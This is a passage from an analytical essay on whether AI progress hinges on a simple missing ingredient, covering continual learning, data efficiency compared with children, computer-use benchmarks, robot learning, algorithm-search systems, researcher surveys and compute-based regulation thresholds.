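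Douglas didn't say what would count as "satisfying". If regular updates from users' behaviour are enough, Cursor fulfilled his prediction by March 2026. Most people who discuss continual learning want a general model that masters a particular job over weeks and keeps its other abilities. By that stricter standard, his prediction had not come true by early December, and only a surprising announcement would change that before the end of the year.

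### The record

| Entry | Learning after deployment |
|---|---|
| Measured failure | No improvement over 30 playthroughs of a board game in July 2026, with scores far below expert players'. GPT-6 Astra plays much better, but the published averages don't show whether it improves with practice. No controlled trial has lasted for weeks on a real job |
| Rival explanations excluded | Epoch AI says that understanding the game's images isn't the bottleneck. Poor notes, unsuitable rewards and the companies' choice to freeze the weights all remain possible |
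| Response to scale or data | Mixed. Subspace Tuning forgets less in larger models, but Transformer mentions some evidence that larger models forget more under ordinary training |
| Smallest known remedy | None for the whole gap. Simple retrieval added 7.5 points in text-based games, and one changed constant removed 39 to 68 per cent of forgetting in most settings, with up to 12 billion weights |

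Unsuitable rewards deserve more attention as a possible cause of the gap in learning after deployment. Developers usually train models on separate tasks and wipe the context between them, so models get no reward for writing notes that would help them next month. An inexpensive test would be to train a model on series of ten related tasks and reward it only for its result on the tenth. If it learned to keep useful notes, and the skill carried over to unfamiliar jobs, much of the gap would have come from the training objective.

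If the weights do have to change, the system will probably need replay or restricted updates to protect old knowledge, a routine that preserves plasticity, and some way to choose what is worth learning. The first two each take well under a thousand lines of code, and even with the third, there would be no more than half a dozen simple ingredients. It is less certain that they would work together without constant retuning. The one-line change to Adam helps a lot with Korean but very little with English instructions, and Cursor had to keep repairing its rewards for a single kind of work.

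## A worked case: learning from little data and from the physical world

A system that kept learning on the job could still learn slowly. Children pick up a language from far fewer words than a model reads, and teenagers learn to drive in weeks. If models learn slowly because of the learning rule itself, better notes and replay won't help much. The testable claim is that current methods need far more experience than people do to reach the same ability, and so can't acquire abilities for which experience is scarce.

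### The words a child hears

*What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates that a child who hears language for eight hours a day hears about 42 million words between the ages of one and five. That is 11,680 hours at 3,600 words an hour, the average in one collection of recordings. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, says that children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, and that even open-source language models routinely train on trillions of words.

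A model trained on ten trillion words gets about 240,000 times as many as a child who hears 42 million. For language, Patel's claim that models are a millionth as efficient as people during training holds only if the child has heard about 10 million words. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* calculates that a child would have to hear 200 million words a day until the age of 13 to match the amount of text a typical model learns from.

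These ratios overstate the difference in learning, because a model also learns chemistry, tax law and a dozen programming languages. Comparing grammar alone is fairer. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracks a model with 160 million weights as it trains on the equivalent of about 230 billion words. By the end, the model picked the grammatical sentence in 74 per cent of test pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Children have heard roughly 100 million words by age 13, so the model was trained on about 2,300 times as many.

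### Counting sight and evolution

Children also learn from what they see, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped. The table converts all this to bytes, using six bytes per word and, as a rough guess, two million bytes a second from the eyes during those 11,680 hours. A model trained on ten trillion words gets 60 trillion bytes.

| What counts as the child's data | Bytes | Model's data as a multiple |
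|---|---|---|
| Words heard | 250 million | 240,000 |
| Words and the genome | 1 billion | 60,000 |
| Words, the genome and sight | 84 trillion | 0.7 |

The amount of visual data children receive can't fully explain how they learn language from far fewer words than language models need. Counting that data closes the gap in raw bytes, but most of it repeats what the eyes saw a moment earlier, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk.

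The genome's 750 megabytes make little difference to the ratio, although they came from a great deal of experience. Ten thousand parents per generation for 80,000 generations would make 800 million lives. But each life adds very little information to the genome. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that a whole life is a single data point on the evolutionary scale. Any knowledge of language and the world that people inherit through evolution also has to fit into the genome. Pre-training could give a model a similar head start, as Amodei argues, but the model would then have to learn new things about as quickly as a child does.

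*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) lists three possible reasons children learn from less data than large language models: the concepts they already have, the connection between words and what they see or touch, and conversation with people who respond to them.

### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to test such ideas since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Since 2025, the rules have also limited total reading, including repeats, to ten times those amounts. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report these average scores on language tasks:

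| Model | Words of text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 10 million | 49.1 |
| Winner of the smaller track | 10 million | 58.3 |
| Plain GPT-2 | 100 million | 55.4 |
| Winner of the larger track | 100 million | 58.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner | 100 million | 63.0 |

The winner of the smaller track learned by filling in hidden words, which its training program selected according to how hard they were for the model to predict. It beat a plain GPT-2 trained on ten times as much text. The organisers did little to tune GPT-2, so the comparison overstates the winner's advantage, but it still shows that a better method can make up for having much less data. In the larger track, no entry beat GPT-BERT, which combines filling in hidden words with predicting the next word.

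The challenge has also tested two of Frank's explanations, without much success. The best model that learned from pictures as well as text scored 55.8, and the best that practised with a larger model as its teacher scored 54.4. Neither result rules out the explanation it tested. Charpentier and colleagues admit the ready-made image data they supplied may have held back the models that used pictures, and a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for a parent naming the toy in a child's hand.

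The fourth round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). On 8 September 2026, the best public score in the smaller English track was 42.25. This score is a new average of nine measures, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 scores. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their AI research system planned and ran its own experiments to build the winning model. The best model from another team scored 41.80.

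In Yang and colleagues' comparison, ten leading entries picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67 to 73 per cent of the time. The model that read 230 billion words scored only slightly higher, at 74 per cent, although the two evaluations may differ in detail. Much of the data gap in grammar therefore seems to come from ordinary training using data wastefully. On questions about everyday physical actions, the same ten entries scored 36 to 41 per cent, close to the 37.5 per cent expected from guessing.

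*Baby Scale* (2026) found a similar division when it trained models on transcripts of what young children heard. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more text, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than with synthetic text. Children presumably learn much about meaning and the world from things other than words. The recordings also miss much of what children hear. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) pooled several children's transcripts and had only 4.67 million words.

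Architecture can help too. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) changed how attention handles relations between words, and its model beat the GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine measures in the larger track. But a model can score well on some tests without having a child's command of language. Charpentier and colleagues report that in 2025 the models still scored below people on language-understanding tasks. Askari and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, such as staying relevant.

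Frank found that as children learn more words, they get more out of each additional word they hear, while language models get only constant proportional returns, even when they train on speech directed at children. Better training tricks may not remove this difference, and it is the best evidence here that the learning rule lacks something. But children may speed up because they grow, move around more and start to ask questions, which a model reading a fixed text can't do.

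### Tasks that a model can repeat

Dwarkesh Patel argues that this need for data determines which skills models acquire. Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results can be checked, but he thinks they must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Programming is grindable because each copy can have its own identical set of files. An Amazon order is just as easy to check, but Amazon would soon block a thousand bots placing orders, so developers first have to build a replica of the site. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason models have improved more slowly at operating a computer through its screen than at programming. He also mentions a shortage of good visual training data.

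Suppose one approach to a task works 50 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent. A learner that sees only successes and failures needs about 400 attempts at each to tell them apart reliably. With replicas, those 800 attempts might take an afternoon, but nobody can found 800 companies. Patel gives business, court cases and elections as examples of work where results take months or years and nobody can go back and change one decision.

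People cope because they can learn why an attempt failed. For example, a shopkeeper may notice that customers liked the product but left when they saw the price. Patel's argument therefore depends on models being unable to draw such lessons from a few attempts. Having many users can also partly make up for a lack of repeated attempts, as Cursor's regular updates to its coding model show, but a task like running an election campaign doesn't have thousands of users a day.

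*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests his main example. Its 108 computer tasks include filing an expense claim with evidence from receipts, emails and bank records. A task typically takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. It scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, an older test with much shorter tasks.

Opus 4.8 also earned 54.8 per cent of the points for partial progress on the new tasks, which can't be compared with a completion rate. If the completed tasks earned full marks, the others earned about 43 per cent on average, but a partly finished expense claim is of little use to a company. Comparing scores from different harnesses also requires caution. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let its agent run text commands as well as click and type, which most of the official baselines couldn't do.

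The results only partly support Patel. The designers had to build 31 replica websites, which fits his point that such practice material takes a lot of work. But the agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and correcting their own mistakes. These were bigger problems than basic control of the screen. Almost none of the agents succeeded completely on the longest tasks. More practice at checkouts wouldn't obviously fix these problems, though practice on long tasks might.

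Several stronger models have come out since June, so 20.6 per cent is probably no longer the best score. A high score from a model trained on similar replicas would show that too little repetition was the obstacle in computer use. To show that the skill generalises, the model would also have to do well in an office with software it had never practised on.

### Paying for training once

The usual reply to Patel is that a model only has to be trained once, and this looks strong when the training data is averaged over all the sessions that use it. Ten trillion words spread over a billion sessions come to 10,000 words per session, about what a child hears in three hours. Whether the reply holds then depends on how quickly a model learns within a session.

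Models can learn quickly in small environments. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in about half as many actions as the median person. It could not have done that if its learning within a session were a millionth as efficient as a person's.

BabyLM shows how much this ability depends on earlier training. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test models by putting examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from them. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, two to four times the total amount of training that the larger track allows. A model may therefore need a large body of training data before it can learn efficiently from a few examples.

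Patel doubts that this efficiency will extend to long, messy projects. He takes Amodei's remark about contexts longer than those used in training as a hint that models trained on short tasks don't automatically become good at long ones. The results on the longest OSWorld 2.0 tasks fit that view, but they come from older models and don't isolate the cause.

A more direct experiment would teach an invented language to a pre-trained model and a group of adults, using the same lessons and conversations, then test both on new sentences. Both would start with a great deal of prior learning, since the adults already speak a language. If the model needed no more lessons than the adults, the only drawback of its pre-training would be the cost. If it needed a hundred times as many, the way it learns would be missing something that more pre-training in existing languages might not supply.

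### Learning by watching and by doing

Dupoux and colleagues think current AI lacks control over its own learning. A toddler with a new toy may press its buttons, watch another child play with it, listen to a parent or imagine what it could do. In AI, engineers choose the training material and decide when to switch from predicting text to learning from rewards. The proposal would transfer these decisions to the machine, using three parts:

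1. *System A* learns from observation. It predicts some parts of what it sees, hears or reads from other parts, as a language model does in pre-training.
2. *System B* learns from action. It tries things and adjusts its behaviour to the results, as in reinforcement learning.
3. *System M* is the controller. It monitors a few simple signals, such as surprise, uncertainty and the body's energy level, and decides what the other two should attend to, when they should learn and when they should replay old memories.

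Systems A and B are meant to help each other. A body with 200 joints that can each move in two directions has about 10<sup>60</sup> possible movements at every moment, far too many to try at random. System A can narrow the search by grouping movements into skills and predicting their effects. System B can turn an object over or walk around it, which gives System A data that passive observation would miss.

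Imitation requires learning both from little data and from the physical world. A child who watches someone open a jar has to work out what changed, translate the other person's movements into its own, try them and correct the mistakes. Robot developers often avoid the translation by recording the robot while a person steers it remotely, but these recordings are slow to collect.

The controller might need only a short description. Dupoux and colleagues want it fixed from birth, like a table of rules for when to explore, plan or act. Many of the signals it would use are easy to compute. For example, newborn babies' preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a light background. Two learning systems and a table of rules could easily count as half a dozen simple ingredients.

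But nobody knows what the rules should be. Dupoux and colleagues propose finding them by simulated evolution, which would adjust the starting design after each life according to how well the whole life went. Millions of lives with millions of learning steps each would take at least a trillion steps. People would still have to write the measure of success and the simulated worlds, and purpose-built worlds count toward the length of the algorithm. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners of this kind are "probably decades away".

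Current agents already do some of System M's work. A coding agent can read a manual, try a command, notice an error and return to the manual. It has learned to switch between observation and action without a separate controller, though switching during a session doesn't change its weights. The proposal would be much more convincing if a small working version learned faster than an ordinary agent with the same experience.

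### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

LeCun's preferred way to learn from observation is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts every pixel of a video has to guess how each leaf on a tree will move, which is both difficult and useless. A JEPA predicts a compressed description in which such details can be left out. For video, training works roughly like this:

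1. Hide part of a clip. Call the visible part *x* and the hidden part *y*.
2. Use a network called an encoder, *E*, to turn the visible part into a list of numbers. A slowly changing copy of the encoder, *Ē*, produces a list for the hidden part.
3. Have a second network, the predictor *P*, guess the hidden part's numbers from the visible part's.
4. Adjust the encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance between the guess and the actual list:

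$$\text{penalty}=\lVert P(E(x))-\bar E(y)\rVert$$

If the encoder gave every clip the same list of numbers, the guess would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. Training doesn't adjust the slow copy directly, which helps prevent this.

For a robot to use the predictor to choose its actions, the predictor also has to learn how each action changes the description. The robot then gets a picture of the goal. It tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. If three sequences are predicted to end at distances of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 from the goal, it picks the second. It carries out only the first action in that sequence, then looks again and repeats the calculation in case the prediction was wrong.

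The news site Transformer describes a robot that used V-JEPA 2 to move objects it had never seen before. Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta presented the system in 2025. They had trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In unfamiliar laboratories, the robot picked up a new object and put it in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, with people supplying pictures of the intermediate steps.

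V-JEPA 2 follows the same pattern as language models, with a huge amount of general training and a small amount for the particular job. The training for the job used 62 hours of data, which is impressively little and close to the 50 hours of supervised driving that Florida requires of a teenager. But the general training used a million hours of video, about 86 times a child's estimated 11,680 hours of exposure to language. V-JEPA 2 therefore doesn't show that predicting descriptions lets a system learn about the world from as little experience as a child needs.

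### Robots built on language models

Other researchers start with a model trained on text and pictures and teach it to produce movements. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor RT-1, which lacked that general training. In 2025, Physical Intelligence showed that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Its training data included about 400 hours of household work by mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, together with data from the web and from other kinds of robot.

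These results are evidence that text and pictures can help with physical skill. They don't show which approach is better, because the robots, tasks and amounts of help differed. They also date from 2023 and 2025, so they can't settle which approach leads in late 2026. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same robot, recordings and unfamiliar tasks, then measure how much the success rate rises with each extra hour of practice.

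Driving is another example of how much practice machines use. According to Transformer, Waymo's driving system has travelled more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. A teenager who practises for fifty hours at 30 miles an hour covers 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven at least 130,000 times as far. But the teenager already knows what pedestrians are and how they behave. Much of Waymo's mileage also comes from carrying passengers, so the total doesn't show how many miles the system needed to become competent.

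The workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond*, by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, goes further and suggests that general intelligence may need a body, partly because every agreed example of it has one. This is weak evidence, because those examples also share other traits, such as eating and sleeping. Dupoux and colleagues argue more convincingly that systems that only watch struggle to tell causes from correlations. But a language model can partly overcome this without a physical body by running experiments in a simulated world or on a computer.

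### One ingredient, several or more data

The evidence doesn't point to one simple missing ingredient. Grammar learning improves with better training objectives, physical skill improves with the right kind of recordings, and long computer tasks seem to need better memory for instructions and more checking. A single improvement to the learning rule could help with all three, but no experiment has shown one that does.

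A combination of several modest ingredients and more suitable data fits the results better. The most successful changes can be described briefly, which favours the claim that the algorithm is simple. But replica offices and hand-made lessons count toward the algorithm's length, so a learner that needed new ones for every profession wouldn't be simple. Frank's finding that children's learning speeds up is the strongest reason to think something more basic is missing.

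| Entry | Learning from little data and from the physical world |
|---|---|
| Measured failure | In 2025, models trained on up to 100 million words scored below people on language-understanding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6 per cent of OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026; people's completion rate under the same conditions is missing |
| Rival explanations excluded | Poor control of the screen doesn't explain most failures on long computer tasks. Children's innate knowledge, physical experience and conversation remain possible explanations for their faster learning of language |
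| Response to scale or data | Models' word learning doesn't speed up with more text, as children's does. General training on text, pictures and video reduces the robot practice needed for new tasks |
| Smallest known remedy | None for the whole gap. In BabyLM, a model that practised on hard words beat a plain GPT-2 with ten times the text. V-JEPA 2 needed under 62 hours of robot recordings for simple tasks, after a million hours of video |

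## Whether a simple missing ingredient would be found soon

Nobody has yet closed the gaps in lasting learning and learning from little data. Even if each has a simple fix, researchers won't necessarily find it within a few years, because how simple an idea is doesn't reliably predict how long it takes to find.

### Simple in hindsight

Byrnes, who takes the human cortex as proof that a simple core of intelligence exists, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that such a core can go undiscovered for a long time. One of his examples is causal inference, the study of when data show that one thing causes another. He says the subject was confused for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

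A 1980s British study of kidney stones illustrates the confusion. Surgery succeeded in 78 per cent of cases and a newer, gentler treatment in 83 per cent. Yet surgery did better on both small stones, by 93 to 87 per cent, and large ones, by 73 to 69. Doctors had used surgery for most of the large stones, which are harder to treat. In Pearl's method, the researcher draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. Stone size affects both the choice of treatment and the result, so the fair comparison is between stones of the same size. If patients were instead grouped by something the treatment changed, such as blood pressure afterwards, the totals would be the better guide. Statisticians had discussed the puzzle since at least 1951, but Pearl published his rules only in the 1990s, although the basic ones fit on a page or two.

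Byrnes's other main example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Nobody has proved it, even with a million-dollar prize on offer, though he thinks the proof could be elegant. Without a proof to examine, the example shows only that a problem can stay unsolved despite a large reward, not that its answer is short.

He also mentions suitcases with wheels, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These really are simple ideas that came late, but hardly anyone was looking for them, whereas thousands of people are looking for new ideas in AI.

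### Ideas that had to wait

The history of AI has closer parallels. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method behind backpropagation in 1970. It became widely known in 1986, and most of the field adopted it only after 2012, when a network called AlexNet cut the error in an image-recognition contest from 26 to 15 per cent. Lack of attention explains part of the first delay. As Transformer recounts, the brain-inspired approach had lost out to hand-coded rules by 1971. After 1986 the main obstacles were data and computation. Training AlexNet took 1.2 million labelled photographs and most of a week on two gaming graphics cards.

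Reinforcement learning had a similar delay. In 1992 Ronald Williams published the basis of the update rule that companies now use to train reasoning models, but language models were not good enough to learn from it until 2024.

In both cases somebody had written the idea down decades before it worked well. The missing ingredients for general intelligence may also already be in print, in papers whose small experiments looked unimpressive. If so, progress depends less on new insight than on somebody trying the right old idea at a large enough scale.

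### The objection from heavy investment

One objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody would already have found a much more powerful method if one existed. Byrnes associates this argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve in many steps rather than one leap. Byrnes concedes that in potentially very profitable technologies, sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare.

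How strong the objection is depends on which effort we count. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something hasn't happened in *E* units of effort, the chance that it happens in the next *n* is about

$$\frac{n}{E+n}$$

Suppose a steady number of people have looked for a better learning algorithm for 40 years without finding one. The chance that they find it in the next ten years is then 10/50, or 20 per cent. If their effort has instead doubled every two years, they will put in as much effort over the next two years as in all the years before, so the chance that they find it in those two years is 50 per cent.

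Heavy investment therefore makes past failure more telling, but it also means that much of the search has only just begun. Spending on AI has grown more like the second case. However, most of the money buys chips, data and refinements of language models. The number of people working on quite different algorithms may have grown far more slowly, and the formula should count their effort. Byrnes, the best-known defender of a simple core, guesses that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, so even he doesn't infer that somebody will find that core soon.

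### What researchers expect

Surveys suggest that many researchers think current AI methods are missing something, but the surveys don't identify what. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report with answers from 475 people, two thirds of them academics and about a fifth students. Its best-known result, quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), is that 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

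The 76 per cent may not be a share of all 475 respondents, as people often cite it, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31 per cent answered those on AI with a body. The wording is a bigger problem, because someone who thinks today's systems lack only one small memory mechanism and someone who thinks we need a whole new science of intelligence could both have answered "unlikely".

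The answers are also old, since AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models had only just appeared. In the same survey, 61.8 per cent of those who answered thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. Models have since become much better at reasoning, mainly through more training, so that estimate now looks too high.

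O’Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey, with 4,260 responses, but they collected them in June and July 2024. A newer and much smaller one comes from the publication Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives these results:

| Opinion | Share |
|---|---|
| AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
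| Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| AGI will arrive within two years | 24.3% |
| AGI will arrive in three to five years | 19.4% |

With 103 people, the first figure could easily be off by ten points in either direction. The fall from 76 to 52 per cent doesn't measure a change of opinion, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. In the table, two thirds say that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and more than half say it needs a breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent hold both views. Presumably most of them expect the breakthrough soon.

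Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of AlexNet's three authors, is the best-known convert. Transformer quotes him as dividing recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Now, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is working on models that predict the effects of actions, and other start-ups are pursuing reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind, an established lab, also announced plans for large models that simulate the world.

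Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he bets there is another architecture to be found that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, reads this as an admission that scaling has failed. That goes too far, because a new architecture could save a great deal of computation without adding any ability that current ones lack.

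Opinion remains divided on whether scaling will keep working. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says that Stanford's long-running study of AI finds scaling is hitting limits, whereas Transformer sees little hard evidence that it will stop working soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this arguably the central disagreement in forecasting AGI. It describes improvement with scale as remarkably regular, but also cites an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. A shortage of text would give companies a strong reason to put more people on new algorithms.

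### Programs that search for algorithms

Altman expects to look for his architecture with AI's help. If programs can do the searching, the number of human researchers matters less.

Normally a person writes the rule by which a reinforcement learner changes its weights. DiscoRL, which a Google DeepMind team described in *Nature* in October 2025, has a neural network in place of that rule:

1. An agent plays a game. Besides choosing actions, it outputs some extra numbers that have no meaning at first.
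2. A second network reads a stretch of play, including the rewards and the agent's outputs, and returns a target for each output. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
3. After several such updates, the program checks how much reward the agent earns. Backpropagation through the updates then gives the direction in which to change the second network, so that its targets help agents more.
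4. Many agents go through this in many games, and they all train the same second network.

The rule trained on 57 Atari games beat the best published hand-written rules on those games, and it also worked well on games outside its training set. The extra numbers had also become useful, since they tended to change shortly before important events such as large rewards.

DiscoRL is good evidence that a short search program can find a better update rule than experts have found. But the rule consists of a network's weights, and nobody can write it down in a few lines. People also chose the games and the scores, and they decided that a rule should take the form of targets for an agent's outputs, so the search couldn't have found an ingredient outside that form.

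AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches through ordinary programs. Language models suggest changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. On about fifty open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in roughly three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It also made a routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut training time by one per cent.

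The matrix result supports Byrnes a little, because many capable people had studied the problem for half a century and missed a short improvement. But saving one multiplication in 49 is a refinement, as is cutting training time by one per cent.

The examples from 2026 are similar. An AI research system built the leading model in BabyLM's smaller English track, and ALMA had GPT-5 write memory programs. Each found better methods for a task that people had already defined and could score within hours or days. Neither came up with anything as new as attention was in its time.

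A really new method usually starts out worse than the old one. If a language model scores 90 on a test and an early version of its eventual successor scores 20, a program that keeps only improvements will discard the successor. ALMA partly avoids this by returning to designs it has seldom tried, but it still needs a score that rises along the way. Ideas that help only at large scale are even harder to find this way, because large training runs are too expensive to repeat thousands of times.

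Byrnes expects language models to help in the search for the new method only as other tools do, such as PyTorch or Google. He says it wouldn't change much if they found the method by themselves, because he is mainly concerned with what happens after it is found.

### After the first promising results

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts a slow search followed by very fast progress. Once a brain-like method does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, he expects that only 0 to 30 more person-years of research will be needed to reach superintelligence, an AI far better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. His upper estimate for the length of this stage is two years, which is how long fifteen people would take to do 30 person-years of work. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which starts from language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

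Byrnes reasons that language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but that imitation also limits how far they can go beyond existing knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go without human games. Most of the effort with AlphaZero went into getting it to play as well as a good human, and going far beyond that took little more than extra training. He thinks the same would be true of general intelligence. Developers could then add neurons, speed and copies. If they got stuck on a detail, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on the brain, which would be much easier to understand once somebody knew the main principle.

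Someone arguing along Christiano's lines would reply that if extra speed and thousands of copies are so useful, developers will use them earlier, to make up for the weaknesses of a half-finished system. The world would then see mediocre versions for years before a brilliant one. Byrnes answers that something would have to hold progress back during those years, and he can't think what it would be.

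Byrnes's own theory includes at least one candidate, the brain's long list of built-in rewards. Writing 20,000 lines of them might take only eight person-years, at ten finished lines a working day. But to find out whether a reward works, developers have to train a system with it and see what it learns. Byrnes thinks training from scratch to adult level might take a couple of weeks, so only about fifty runs would fit into two years if done one after another. Cursor had to revise its rewards repeatedly for a single kind of work. If a general system needed 200 rounds of revision, they would take nearly eight years, unless developers could do many of them in parallel or test the rewards on systems earlier in training.

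Language models took nine years to get from the first transformer to the systems of 2026, which also gives some support to a slower course. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replies that the models' long series of improvements came largely from their dependence on data and computation, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. That may be right, but nobody can check it before such a system exists. Genewein and colleagues write more broadly that the computation and data a new paradigm would need are so hard to predict that forecasts beyond the shift are "quite vacuous".

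### One graphics card and the rules that count computation

The same caution applies to Byrnes's hardware estimate. He guesses that a human-level system could run on about one consumer gaming card and be trained from scratch on it, with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. The largest training runs of that year took roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so his figure comes to about 10<sup>21</sup>. A fast card does about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so training would take about four months on one card or two weeks on eight.

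He bases this on his views about what the brain computes, and doesn't defend it in the essay. Memory is one reason for doubt. At one byte each, the brain's 100 trillion connections would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times what a large gaming graphics card holds. An engineer may not need to copy every connection, but nobody has shown how many could be left out.

The estimate matters for regulation because several laws use computation to decide which models get extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. Byrnes's system would use one ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Even if his estimate were a thousand times too low, the system would use only a tenth of it.

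Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known, so a register of large data centres would help only slightly. Before then, the relevant work would be people experimenting with small models and publishing the results, which he considers almost impossible to regulate. The European law lets officials designate a model below the limit on other grounds, including what it can do. But they would have to learn of the model first, and he expects the decisive version to appear before anyone offers it as a product.

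These rules would work much better if the missing ingredient were an addition to large language models. If a memory mechanism or a better update rule depended on a huge pre-trained model, the developer would still need a training run far above the limits and a data centre that is hard to hide. Most candidates with any published results on practical tasks, from searchable notes to restricted weight updates, are additions of this kind.
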